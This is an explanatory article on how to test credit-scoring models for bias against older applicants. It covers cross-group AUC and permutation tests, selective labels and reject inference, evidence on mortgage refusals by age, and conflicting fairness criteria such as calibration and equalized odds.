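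The other cross-group AUC, 0.60, also has a standard error of 0.015. The disparity between the two, −0.33, therefore has a standard error of 0.02, so chance can't explain a disparity this large. A smaller disparity would be harder to distinguish from chance. If both cross-group AUCs were really 0.81, the standard error of their difference would be 0.03, and chance could easily produce a disparity of 0.05 in either direction. Halving that standard error would take a sample four times as large.

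The share of senior repayers approved is calculated from repayers alone, and with 1,140 of them its standard error is only 1.5 percentage points. A lender with few senior defaulters can therefore still measure wrongful refusals quite precisely, if it knows who would have repaid.

With real scores, the lender has to estimate the variance from the data. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) names DeLong's method as one way to do this. For each repayer, the method finds the share of defaulters with lower scores, and for each defaulter, the share of repayers with higher scores. It divides the variance of the repayers' shares by the number of repayers, does the same for the defaulters, and adds the two results.

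Among the ten applicants in the first example, senior repayer C outscores both younger defaulters, while F and G outscore one each, so their shares are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. One of these three senior repayers outscores younger defaulter E and all three outscore H, so the defaulters' shares are 1/3 and 1. The variances of the two sets of shares are 0.083 and 0.222, which gives an AUC of 0.67 a standard error of √(0.083/3 + 0.222/2), or 0.37. A 95% interval would run from below 0 to above 1, so ten applicants are far too few to support a conclusion about any model.

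### Testing a gap by shuffling ages

A *permutation test* checks whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The lender shuffles the age labels among applicants, recalculates the gap, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the result is significant at the 5% level.

A plain permutation test can report a gap where none exists, because shuffling makes the groups alike in every way, including their repayment rates. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, one with 80% positives and the other with 20%. The classifier missed 10% of positives in both groups, so there was no gap, but a plain permutation test at the 5% level still reported one 12% of the time. Dividing each gap by its estimated standard error before comparing it with the shuffled ones brought this down to 4.9%. A basic bootstrap, which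 resamples people within each group, gave false alarms 11% of the time. A lender whose older and younger applicants default at different rates should therefore use the corrected permutation test.

Missed gaps are at least as concerning as false alarms. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated tests of the area between two groups' ROC curves, a measure common in education research. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between the groups, the test found a real gap at least 80% of the time, the usual standard, only if the AUCs differed by 0.1 or more. When the groups or the outcomes were split 90 to 10, it often missed a difference of that size even with 2,000 cases. Credit data usually have both kinds of imbalance, so "no significant difference" in a small sample is poor evidence of equal treatment.

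The area between the curves also cannot be negative, so random differences in either direction add to it. In most of the settings simulated in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), small samples skewed the measure upwards, which can make random variation look like a disparity.

Unequal group sizes can reverse a comparison. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, propose a score called Rank Graduation Fairness. They order all applicants by prediction error, the distance between the predicted probability and the outcome, and plot each group's running total as a share of all applicants' error. They then top up each group's curve evenly so that both end at 1. The score is 1 minus the scaled distance between the curves, so a higher value should mean a fairer model.

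Atif and Giudici simulated 5,000 people, 10% of them in a minority group that followed the same rules as everyone else. They then added noise to the minority's predictions. With logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from 0.05 to 0.11, yet the fairness score also rose, from 0.59 to 0.72. The same thing happened with all four types of model they tried.

The topping-up is the likely cause. If a group has a tenth of the total error, nine-tenths of its curve is filler, so the curve differs from the majority's even when the model treats both groups alike. Worse predictions for the minority raised its share of the error and reduced the filler, which brought the curves closer together. Atif and Giudici's permutation test corrects for this by subtracting the distance that group sizes alone would produce. For logistic regression, the test's *p*-value was 0.70 before they added the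 noise and 0.0009 afterwards.

The test also found a significant difference between two racial groups for all four models when applied to 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems, because the models predicted whether a lender had refused the application, not whether the borrower defaulted. The data also imply that lenders refused about 17% of applications from the majority group and 31% from the minority group, and even accurate probabilities produce larger errors when outcomes are less predictable. The test is further limited for seniors because the size of an error does not show whether a score was too low or too high.

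### Outcomes the lender never observes

All of these calculations assume that the lender knows who would have repaid, but it observes repayment only for applicants it approved. This problem is known as *selective labels*, and more data on approved applicants will not fix it.

The share of repayers approved, or true positive rate, is the worst affected measure. If the data contain only approved applicants, it is 100% for every age group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that the equal-opportunity gap measured this way is always zero, however many creditworthy seniors the lender turns away. They also prove that when approved borrowers in two groups repay at the same rate, the groups as a whole may still repay at different rates.

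Other measures can overstate or understate the gap. Suppose 100 seniors and 100 younger applicants have the same low score, and 70 in each group would repay. The score is then equally accurate for both groups.

1. The lender approves 50 of the younger applicants without further selection, and 35 of them repay.
2. It approves only ten of the seniors, whom a loan officer picked for their large savings. The model does not use savings. All ten repay.
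3. The lender's records now show a repayment rate of 70% for low-scoring younger applicants and 100% for low-scoring seniors.

An auditor would conclude that the model underrates these seniors by 30 points, although it does not underrate them at all. Missing outcomes can also hide a real gap. If the invented lender approves applicants solely by score, with a cut-off of 0.5, and tests the model only on those approved, the cross-group AUCs are 0.55 for senior repayers and 0.79 for younger ones. The disparity shrinks from −0.33 to −0.24, mainly because the data now exclude the low-scoring senior defaulters, whom younger repayers easily outscore.

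When only the score decides, comparing default rates just above the cut-off is still useful, and it requires no data on refused applicants. At the invented lender, 2% of seniors just above the cut-off of 0.5 default, compared with 6% of younger borrowers, which suggests that the lender holds seniors to a stricter standard. Loan officers' exceptions can distort this comparison too, as the ten seniors with savings show.

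*Reject inference* estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid. A simple and popular version labels them all as defaulters. This version can't measure wrongful refusals, because it counts only approved applicants as repayers, which again gives a true positive rate of 100%. More careful versions use a model to predict each missing outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated repayment rate then equals the model's average error on refused applicants multiplied by the group's refusal rate.

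Even errors of equal size therefore do not cancel out. At a cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender refuses 57% of seniors and 24% of younger applicants. If the model underestimates the repayment chances of refused applicants of all ages by 10 points, the estimated repayment rate falls by 5.7 points for seniors and 2.4 for younger applicants. Seniors then appear 3.3 points riskier, although both groups repay equally often.

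Kozodoi and colleagues checked reject inference against real outcomes, which is rarely possible. Monedo, an online lender, had randomly approved 1,967 applicants for small loans in Spain, including people it would normally refuse. In this sample, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants approved in the usual way. Reject inference improved the scoring model only modestly. Better evaluation of the model helped more, and using it to choose how many applicants to approve raised estimated profit by about 8%.

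The evaluation method from Kozodoi and colleagues keeps the known outcomes and draws random ones for refused applicants, using the repayment chances from an earlier score. It calculates a measure, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. The method works for any measure, so a lender could use it for cross-group AUCs. But if the earlier score underrated seniors, the draws would label too many refused seniors as defaulters and so hide part of the problem. Kozodoi and colleagues studied accuracy and profit, so their results don't show how well the method would recover an age gap.

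Approving some applicants at random avoids this circularity. A random sample of 1,967 applicants with the invented lender's proportions would include about 187 senior repayers and ten senior defaulters. That is enough repayers to estimate the share of them who score above the cut-off to within about 7 percentage points, but too few defaulters to estimate a cross-group AUC precisely. The lender could instead concentrate random approvals on seniors who score slightly below the cut-off, and weight each one by the inverse of their chance of approval, so that a person with a one-in-twenty chance counts as twenty people. Weights that large make the estimates unstable. Some of the borrowers approved at random will also default and end up worse off.

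### An order of measurement

A lender that wants to check a model for a gap against seniors could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the age bands before looking at the results, with one boundary at 62 and, if numbers allow, further ones at 70 and 80. Count the repayers, defaulters and refused applicants in each band. A band with ten defaulters cannot support an AUC of its own.
2. Calculate the AUC for all four kinds of pair, and compare senior repayers with younger repayers directly. Report the direction of each gap as well as its size.
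3. Calculate the share of repayers and of defaulters approved in each band, at the cut-off in use and at those the lender might adopt in a tighter or looser year. Since refused applicants' outcomes are missing, repeat this under several assumptions about how many would have repaid.
4. Check calibration in each band, especially near the cut-off. If seniors with a predicted 90% chance of repaying actually repay 96% of the time, their scores are too low. A gap in approval rates with good calibration needs a different response, because groups with different repayment rates generally cannot have both equal error rates and calibrated scores.
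5. Put an interval around every figure, and allow for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level, about one test in 20 will look significant by chance alone. Confirm any surprising gap on a later set of loans before changing the model.

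## What is known about older applicants and access to credit

Average credit scores in the United States rise with age, which is evidence against a general tendency to underrate older people. The FICO score, which most large US lenders use, runs from 300 to 850 and summarises a person's record of borrowing and repaying. Experian's *What Is the Average Credit Score in the US?* gives these averages for September 2025, from the files of the credit bureau Experian, which collects loan records from lenders:

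| Age | Average FICO score |
|---|---|
| 18–28 | 678 |
| 29–44 | 689 |
| 45–60 | 709 |
| 61–79 | 747 |
| 80 and over | 760 |

*FICO Score Credit Insights* (FICO, 2026) reports that the average score for people aged 60 and over has stayed near 752 for seven years. Age does not enter the calculation, but some things that raise a score tend to come with age. Experian mentions long credit histories, which account for 15% of the score, and small or fully repaid mortgages.

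A group can have a high average credit score and still score too low for its risk of default. If older people with a score of 700 defaulted as rarely as younger people with 740, the score would underrate the older people, even if they had the highest average of any age group. Checking for this requires data on who later defaulted.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, used a panel of one million US households from 2004 to 2015 to compare a widely used credit score with their own machine learning model. They defined default as falling 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The conventional score had an average AUC of about 0.85, and their model about 0.91. The conventional score performed worse for young people, and their model ranked the young higher, particularly those who did not default, so other people must have moved down the ranking. One likely reason is that length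 of credit history explained 15% of the variation in the conventional score but only 8% in their model. This suggests that the conventional score favours people with long histories, who are mostly older, by more than their risk justifies.

The score was also least reliable for people with low scores. It assigned the wrong risk category to 47% of subprime borrowers and 70% of those in the next band up, compared with 26% of borrowers in the top band. Seniors with low scores could therefore face large errors even if the score is accurate for most people their age.

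Fairness studies on public loan data mostly find that young applicants are at a disadvantage too, as Kallus and Zhou did in the German credit data. But lenders can still refuse applicants with good scores, and in the US mortgage market they refuse older applicants more often than younger ones.

### Mortgage refusals by age

The main evidence comes from *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* (Amornsiripanitch, 2023), a study by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It uses confidential records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which include each applicant's age. The first version covered about 5 million applications from 2018 to 2020, all from single applicants who wanted to refinance (replace a mortgage with one at a different rate or length) without taking out cash.

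The records do not show whether a homebuyer already owns a home, and owners tend to be both older and safer borrowers. Studying refinancing reduces this problem because everyone who refinances already owns a home. With joint applications, it would have been unclear whose age to use.

The study used a linear regression to estimate how the chance of refusal varied with age among otherwise similar applications. It controlled for credit score, income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, debt payments relative to income, loan and property type, sex, race and ethnicity. It also controlled for the home's neighbourhood, the month of the decision, and whether automated underwriting software, which checks applications, had recommended approval.

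Lenders were 2.4 percentage points more likely to refuse applicants in their 50s than applicants aged 18 to 24. The gap was 3.5 points for applicants in their 60s and 5.5 points for those aged 70 or over. The overall refusal rate was 17.5%. In the same regression, the gap between Black and white applicants was 2.6 points, and the gap between Hispanic and white applicants was 1.6 points. When the regression compared only applicants to the same lender in the same quarter, the gap for people in their 50s fell to 1.07 points, so part of the original gap came from differences in where people applied.

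*Management Science* has since accepted a revised version with more data. Amornsiripanitch's *Online Appendix* to that version describes 7.5 million applications for purchases and refinancing, of which lenders refused 5.65%. The lower rate may reflect stricter selection of applications, since the credit score bands now start at 620. The table below gives average characteristics for the whole sample, but the gap in refusals for refinancing only. The controls in the last column include the lender and the software's recommendation.

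| Age | Credit score | Loan as share of home value | Income | Extra refusals, no controls (points) | Extra refusals, with controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 746 | 87% | $81,000 | Baseline | Baseline |
| 30–39 | 757 | 82% | $113,000 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 40–49 | 751 | 78% | $129,000 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50–59 | 751 | 74% | $123,000 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 60–69 | 761 | 69% | $102,000 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
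| 70 and over | 773 | 63% | $81,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 |

These figures are better because they come from the later version and compare applicants to the same lender. Applicants aged 70 and over had the highest credit scores and borrowed the least relative to the value of their homes, yet lenders refused them most often. They had lower incomes than middle-aged applicants, but income does not explain the gap either. In another test on the full sample, Amornsiripanitch reweighted the younger groups to match the oldest on credit score, income, debt and loan size. The refusal rate for people aged 70 and over was still 2.4 percentage points higher than for people under 30.

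Earlier studies of age and mortgage lending used small samples and found no consistent pattern. Amornsiripanitch cites 2021 work by Kaul and Zhu on loans that let owners borrow against their homes. It found that refusals tend to rise with age when no other factors are controlled for, partly because older applicants have high debts relative to their incomes.

### Explanations for the mortgage gap

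Insufficient collateral, meaning that the home is worth too little to secure the loan, is the reason for refusal that best matches the age pattern. To measure its contribution, Amornsiripanitch counted refusals for this reason as approvals and ran the regression again. The gap for people in their 50s fell from 1.07 points to 0.33, a drop of about 70%. Across the three oldest groups, collateral accounted for 50% to 70% of the gap between applicants to the same lender.

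Older owners may find it harder to maintain their homes. Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang found in *Aging and Housing Returns* that homes sold by older people had fewer major renovations and more often showed poor upkeep. But a lender's recorded reason may not fully explain a refusal. A lender worried about an older applicant for some other reason could ask for more collateral, then record the refusal as a collateral problem.

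One such worry is that the borrower will die before repaying. The heirs may then pay the loan off early or take it over, or the lender may have to foreclose, and each outcome makes the loan less predictable. Refusals follow the pattern of death rates. With full controls, Amornsiripanitch found that each extra year of age raised the chance of refusal by about 0.05 points for men under 70 and 0.20 points for men of 70 and over. The increases were 0.03 and 0.07 points for women, who also have lower death rates in old age. The journal version of *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* reports in its abstract that tests using the COVID-19 pandemic, which was most dangerous for older people, suggest that mortality risk explains part of the gap. Mortality risk cannot easily explain the whole gap, because refusals also rise with age among young borrowers, who rarely die during the first years of a loan.

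Older applicants may also be riskier in ways the records do not show. Many people try to pay off their mortgage before they retire, so those who still have one may be short of money, and the records contain no information on savings. Few people under 30 own a home to refinance, and those who do may be especially good risks. Amornsiripanitch thinks these two effects probably make the estimated gap too large. But the youngest applicants cannot account for the whole gap, because in the later figures people aged 70 and over still had a refusal rate 3.3 points above that of people in their 30s.

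Underwriting models that don't use age could still produce an age gap if they use features that vary with age. The Federal Reserve has examined this possibility for credit bureau scores.

Prejudice is the hardest explanation to test. A prejudiced lender loses less business where it has few competitors, so prejudice might produce larger age gaps in those markets. In the *Online Appendix*, the gap for applicants aged 60 and over was similar or slightly smaller there. Their gap was also not clearly larger in states where people show more implicit bias against the old, although the gap for people in their 40s and 50s was.

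At fintech lenders, which take applications mainly online, the refusal rate for people aged 70 and over was 5.3 percentage points higher than for people under 30, compared with 1.6 points higher at other lenders. This makes face-to-face prejudice a less likely explanation, but it does not show that scoring models are the cause. Fintech lenders may attract different kinds of older applicants or handle appraisals differently.

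The regression shows that refusals rise with age, but not that any lender based a decision on age, and Amornsiripanitch does not call the gap discrimination. Unlike a lender's underwriting model, the regression includes race and sex, which lenders may not use, and leaves out wealth, which they consider. An investigator would have to examine individual lenders' files to establish that a lender based a decision on age.

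### Why refusals do not reveal misranking

A refusal gap is also weak evidence about default models. The mortgage records do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so researchers cannot use them to compare older and younger people who would repay. Many refusals also have little to do with the score. In the later sample, lenders cited insufficient collateral in about a fifth of refusals, more than any other reason in the appendix, and an applicant with an excellent score can still be refused because of a low appraisal.

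The controls make it even harder to detect unfair scores. Suppose the credit score underrates seniors, so that a senior with a score of 700 is safer than a 40-year-old with 700. If a lender refuses both equally often, the regression shows no gap, because it compares refusal rates among people with the same score. The senior may still be refused a loan because their score is 700 when it should be 740. The figures without controls include any effect of unfair scores, but also of everything else that differs between age groups.

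The results for automated underwriting software are more relevant to models. For refinancing, Amornsiripanitch found no significant difference between applicants under 30 and those aged 60 or over in how often the software recommended refusal, with or without controls. This suggests that much of the gap arises later, when lenders appraise the home, verify documents and make the final decision.

For applicants aged 70 and over, the 95% interval for the rate of recommended refusals, with controls, runs from about 0.6 percentage points below the youngest group to 0.5 above it. The software recommended refusal for only 1.4% of applications in the full sample, so the interval includes gaps that would be large in relative terms. The 2023 version also reported that the software recommended approval less often for older applicants. That is compatible with the refusal result because the software sometimes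 lacks the information to make a recommendation, and the earlier measure counted those cases as not approved.

The study's results on interest rates come closest to comparing older and younger borrowers who repay. Lenders sell many mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that set fees using a published grid, based mainly on credit score and loan size relative to the home's value. Among loans in the same grid cell, from the same lender and neighbourhood, borrowers aged 70 and over paid about 0.05 percentage points more interest than those under 30. On a loan of $276,000, the sample average, the difference is roughly $140 in the first year.

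For nearly 800,000 of these loans, the appendix also accounts for whether the borrower later fell behind, defaulted or repaid early. In the regression that compares loans from the same neighbourhood and month, the oldest group paid 0.056 to 0.058 points more interest, whether or not these outcomes were included. Older borrowers therefore paid slightly more than younger ones whose loans turned out the same way.

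The difference is small. Low scores do not explain it, because the comparison is between borrowers at the same position on the grid. Shopping habits may explain part of it. In survey data, borrowers aged 70 and over were 13 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to have checked elsewhere that their terms were reasonable.

### What a split at 25 hides

Unlike the mortgage applications, public credit datasets record who defaulted, but researchers usually split them at age 25, which makes them hard to use for questions about seniors. In the eight datasets that Medina-Olivares and colleagues used, 2% to 23% of people were 25 or younger, so the "older" group made up at least 77% of each dataset.

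Splitting applicants at age 25 can give a misleading picture of who is at a disadvantage. At a cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender from the earlier examples approves 79% of younger repayers and 44% of senior repayers. Suppose the 79% applies to people aged 25 to 61, the lender approves 70% of repayers under 25, and seniors are a tenth of repayers aged 25 and over. The lender then approves about 75% of all repayers aged 25 and over. A study that splits at 25 would find that the under-25s are five points behind the older group, although seniors are 26 points behind the under-25s.

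A correction based on this split could make matters worse. If the lender closed the five-point gap by lowering the scores of everyone aged 25 and over, it would turn away even more seniors who would have repaid.

If a dataset includes exact ages, researchers can move the age cutoff to 62, but small datasets may contain too few seniors. The South German Credit data cover 1,000 applicants, of whom 30% defaulted. If 5% were seniors and they defaulted at the overall rate, the data would include 35 seniors who repaid and 15 who defaulted, too few to estimate a cross-group AUC precisely. Under the same assumptions, the much larger Give Me Some Credit data would include about 7,000 seniors who repaid and 500 who defaulted.

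### Older age bands and other countries

Some researchers do use older age groups. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing for Causal Fairness*, write that credit models often rate older groups as riskier, citing a 2022 review of machine learning in credit risk. In their own experiment, they used records of 32,581 borrowers and treated people over 40 and people over 50 as separate groups. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they altered or removed information about a sensitive attribute, such as membership of one of these groups.

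This experiment does not confirm the claim about older people. The measure runs from 0 to 1, so it shows how far the predictions move but not whether older borrowers are scored as riskier or safer. Three-quarters of the borrowers were about 30 or younger, so few were near 62. Fu and colleagues also suggest tolerating larger differences for age than for race or gender, and a lender that followed this advice could miss a moderate gap that disadvantages seniors.

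Outside the United States, Dobbie and colleagues found bias against older applicants at a British lender of short-term loans, but they studied loan officers' decisions. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use eight datasets that include records from Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, but they split people at age 25, so their results for those countries do not isolate seniors either.

None of these studies measures how often default models in use rank seniors who repay below younger people who repay, or below younger people who default. The credit bureau records that Albanesi and Vamossy used could help measure this for a general credit score. They contain each person's age, score and later defaults, and at least a quarter of the people were 58 or older. They also show defaults on debts to any lender that reports to the bureau, so someone refused by one lender may still have a repayment record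 with another. Testing a lender's own model would require that lender's scores, applicants' exact ages and some evidence of how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

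## Fairness criteria that conflict, and the arguments for choosing among them

A lender that finds a gap against seniors still has to decide whether the gap is unfair. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in the machine learning literature and find no agreement on which to prefer. Most belong to one of three families, which require that groups have equal approval rates, equal error rates, or the same default risk at a given score. If seniors and younger applicants repay at different rates, a lender generally can't satisfy all three.

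### Three families of criteria

*Independence*, also called statistical parity or demographic parity, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. A lender that approves 70% of younger applicants must approve 70% of seniors, whatever their repayment rates. Checking this requires no repayment data, so selective labels do not affect the check. But the criterion does not depend on who would repay, so a lender could meet it by approving the safest younger applicants and a random selection of seniors.

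Hurlin and colleagues also describe *conditional statistical parity*, which compares approval rates only among applicants in the same risk class, such as people with similar incomes and credit histories. The regressions of mortgage refusals on age apply much the same idea.

*Separation* requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across age groups, a condition that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced as equalized odds. Among people who would repay, seniors must get loans as often as younger applicants, and the same must hold among people who would default. Equal opportunity applies this requirement only to those who would repay. It matches the complaint of a creditworthy senior who was refused a loan.

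*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) states similar conditions for scores instead of decisions. *Balance for the positive class* requires that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* requires that defaulters do.

*Sufficiency* requires seniors and younger applicants with the same score to repay at the same rate. Calibration also requires that rate to equal the predicted chance of repayment, so among applicants with a score of 80%, 80% must repay in both groups.

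*Predictive parity* applies the idea to decisions. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines it for one side of the cut-off. For approved borrowers, it requires the same share to repay in each group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) also requires refused applicants to have the same repayment rate in each group. Sufficiency protects seniors against a score that exaggerates their risk, but it allows a lender to refuse more of them if their risk really is higher.

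### A calibrated score that places senior repayers lower

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true chance of repaying and uses it as the score. The score is then perfectly calibrated for both seniors and younger applicants. Half of the seniors have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 70% chance, so their repayment rate is 80%. Half of the younger applicants have a 95% chance and half have an 85% chance, so their repayment rate is 90%.

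Out of 200 seniors, 100 have a score of 0.9 and 90 of them repay, while the other 100 have a score of 0.7 and 70 of them repay. The 160 repayers have an average score of (90 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.7) / 160, or about 0.81. Out of 200 younger applicants, 100 have a score of 0.95 and 95 of them repay, while the other 100 have a score of 0.85 and 85 of them repay. These 180 repayers have an average score of (95 × 0.95 + 85 × 0.85) / 180, or about 0.90. Senior repayers score about 0.09 lower on average, even though every score equals the repayment rate of the applicants who receive it. The cross-group AUC is also poor, with a senior repayer outscoring a younger defaulter in only 42% of pairs.

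How many senior repayers the lender refuses depends on its cut-off:

| Share of applicants | Seniors, cut-off 0.80 | Younger, cut-off 0.80 | Seniors, cut-off 0.88 | Younger, cut-off 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants approved | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers approved | 56% | 100% | 56% | 53% |
| Defaulters approved | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
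| Refused applicants who would repay | 70% | Nobody refused | 70% | 85% |

The scores are the same at both cutoffs. At 0.80, approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both age groups, but the lender refuses 44% of the seniors who would repay and none of the younger applicants who would. At 0.88, approval rates are equal and error rates are nearly equal, but approved seniors default twice as often as approved younger borrowers.

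Because every approved applicant had at least a 0.88 chance of repaying, the higher default rate among seniors approved at that cut-off does not mean that the lender was lenient with them. A group's default rate is an average over everyone above the cut-off, so it can differ between groups even if the lender holds them all to the same standard. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues call this problem *inframarginality* in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*.

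American credit scores show a similar conflict in practice. *Credit Access in the United States* reports that Black people and people from low-income families fall behind more often than others with the same score, so the scores understate their risk when judged by calibration. Yet these groups also receive lower scores than other people with the same future repayment behaviour. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, Black 25-year-olds with spotless past and future records score on average over 30 points lower than their white counterparts. These results concern race and family background, so they do not show whether older people's scores are too high or too low by either test.

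### Why the criteria conflict

A short calculation links the error rates to predictive parity. Let *p* be a group's repayment rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved applicants who repay. Approved repayers make up *p* × TPR of the group, and approved defaulters make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. For every approved repayer there are (1 − PPV) / PPV approved defaulters, so

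(1 − PPV) / PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × TPR]

Rearranging gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova derived this identity for tools that predict reoffending. In lending, it implies that if two groups have the same positive predictive value and true positive rate but different repayment rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a lender achieves a PPV of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.8 in both age groups, and that 80% of seniors and 90% of younger applicants would repay. The false positive rate is then 4 × 0.0526 × 0.8, or 17%, for seniors and 9 × 0.0526 × 0.8, or 38%, for younger applicants. Per thousand applicants in each group, the lender approves about 34 of the 200 seniors who would default and 38 of the 100 younger applicants who would default.

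Under the identity, which group loses depends on which measures the lender holds equal. If the lender instead held the false positive rate at 17% and the PPV at 0.95 in both groups, it would approve 80% of seniors who would repay but only 36% of younger applicants who would.

Small differences in repayment rates matter because default is rare. If 97% of seniors and 98% of younger applicants repay, the factor *p* / (1 − *p*) is 32 for seniors and 49 for younger applicants. If the two groups also had equal PPVs and TPRs, the lender would approve younger defaulters about 1.5 times as often as senior ones.

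Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. A calibrated score can have the same average among repayers in both groups, and the same average among defaulters, only if the groups repay at equal rates or the model predicts perfectly. The reason is simple. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its repayment rate. If repayers average *x* and defaulters average *y*, then

*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, and therefore *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*)

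If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, they must have the same *p*, unless the model is perfect. In that case *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the fraction on the right is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the repayment rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Equal repayment rates make the criteria compatible but do not guarantee that a lender meets them. Suppose 90% of each age group repays, but the model has little information about seniors and gives them all a score of 0.9. It gives half of the younger applicants 0.99 and the other half 0.81. The score is calibrated in both groups, yet a cut-off of 0.95 approves 55% of younger repayers and no seniors. Better information about seniors would reduce this gap without making the lender choose between criteria.

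Some researchers have looked for weaker conditions that a lender could meet together. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues) found that a calibrated score can equalize one kind of error between groups, but not both. *Base rate tracking* is weaker than calibration and requires only that the difference between groups' average scores match the difference between their repayment rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that this also conflicts with equalized odds, except in trivial cases. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes another weaker condition, Spanning, which avoids the conflict. But a lender that adopts it gives up full calibration, so the same score may mean different risks at different ages.

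### Decisions that keep sufficiency

Decisions based on calibrated scores do not necessarily satisfy sufficiency. With the cut-off of 0.88 in the table above, the two groups' repayment rates are 90% and 95% among approved applicants, and 70% and 85% among refused ones.

Benger and Ligett worked out how to make the best possible decisions when both rates must be equal across groups. Their three-step method applies to calibrated scores with a finite number of values.

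1. For each group, find every combination of repayment rates that the lender could produce among approved and refused applicants. For a given approval rate, a cut-off makes the two rates as different as possible. Deciding some cases by lottery brings them closer together.
2. Keep the combinations that are possible in every group.
3. Choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

The chosen combination is often worse than a cut-off could achieve in one of the groups. The lender must then make some decisions in that group at random, refusing some people with high scores and approving some with low ones.

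In a test on US credit scores for white and Black consumers, the most accurate decisions without a fairness constraint were correct 88.2% of the time. Among approved applicants, 91% of the white group and 79% of the Black group repaid. Among refused applicants, 20% of the white group and 13% of the Black group would have repaid. Benger and Ligett's method equalized these rates across the two groups, at 91% for approved applicants and 23% for refused ones, and accuracy fell to 86.8%.

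Although this loss of accuracy was small, the effect on Black applicants was substantial. Raising the repayment rate among approved Black applicants from 79% to 91% required a stricter cut-off, and more of those refused were creditworthy. Decisions for white applicants became partly random. If seniors had the lower repayment rate, exact sufficiency could likewise require a higher cut-off for them, so it is a poor remedy for wrongful refusals.

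Sometimes no solution exists. In the example with four repayment chances, every younger applicant has at least an 85% chance of repaying, so any who are refused must average at least 85%. Refused seniors average at most 80% unless the lender deliberately refuses the safer ones. No sensible rule that refuses people in both groups can make the two averages equal. Benger and Ligett warn that exact solutions become harder to find as the number of groups grows, which is a problem for a lender with five age bands.

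### Accurate risk as the only relevant ground

The mathematics shows which criteria conflict but gives no reason to prefer one. The moral case for calibrated scores with a single cut-off goes as follows:

1. A lender may treat applicants differently only for reasons connected with repayment.
2. The best available estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying covers all those reasons.
3. A calibrated score provides this estimate without favouring any age group.
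4. Applying one cut-off to a calibrated score is therefore fair, even if the lender refuses more senior repayers.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason to care about calibration. If a score of 80% meant a higher chance of repayment for seniors than for younger people, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat the two groups differently.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar view with a thought experiment, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes in a critical reply. Each person has a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. These predictions seem perfectly fair, yet they can violate most of the proposed fairness criteria. The institute accepts the argument but doubts that it applies to most machine learning systems, because they predict one person's outcome from data about many others.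 A 70-year-old's credit score likewise depends on how other people with similar records repaid.

The best objection is to the third premise. A score can be calibrated and still ignore most of what the lender could know. Suppose the lender in the example gave every senior a score of 0.8. The score would still be calibrated, because 80% of seniors repay. But with a cut-off of 0.85, the lender would refuse all of them, including the half with a 0.9 chance of repaying, and approve younger applicants with a 0.85 chance.

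A defender can reply that the second premise requires the *best available* estimate. That is reasonable, but then calibration alone is not enough to establish fairness. The lender would also have to show that it used information about seniors as carefully as information about younger people.

Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, raises a different objection, which applies to the first premise. A proxy can be accurate because of an earlier injustice. In a society that keeps women out of certain schools and jobs, sex predicts who has the skills taught there, but that does not make it acceptable to use sex as a proxy. Seniors' incomes may likewise be low partly because employers pushed them to retire. A model that relies on income could then predict repayment correctly and still add to their disadvantage.

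Gosseries also thinks that age is a more reliable proxy for physical and mental abilities at the extremes of life than in the middle. In *Are early-age limits morally worse than late-age ones?*, Gosseries tentatively suggests that it's more reliable among the young than the old, because people's lives diverge over time. If the same is true of repayment, a score that treats everyone in an age group alike will misjudge more seniors than 20-year-olds.

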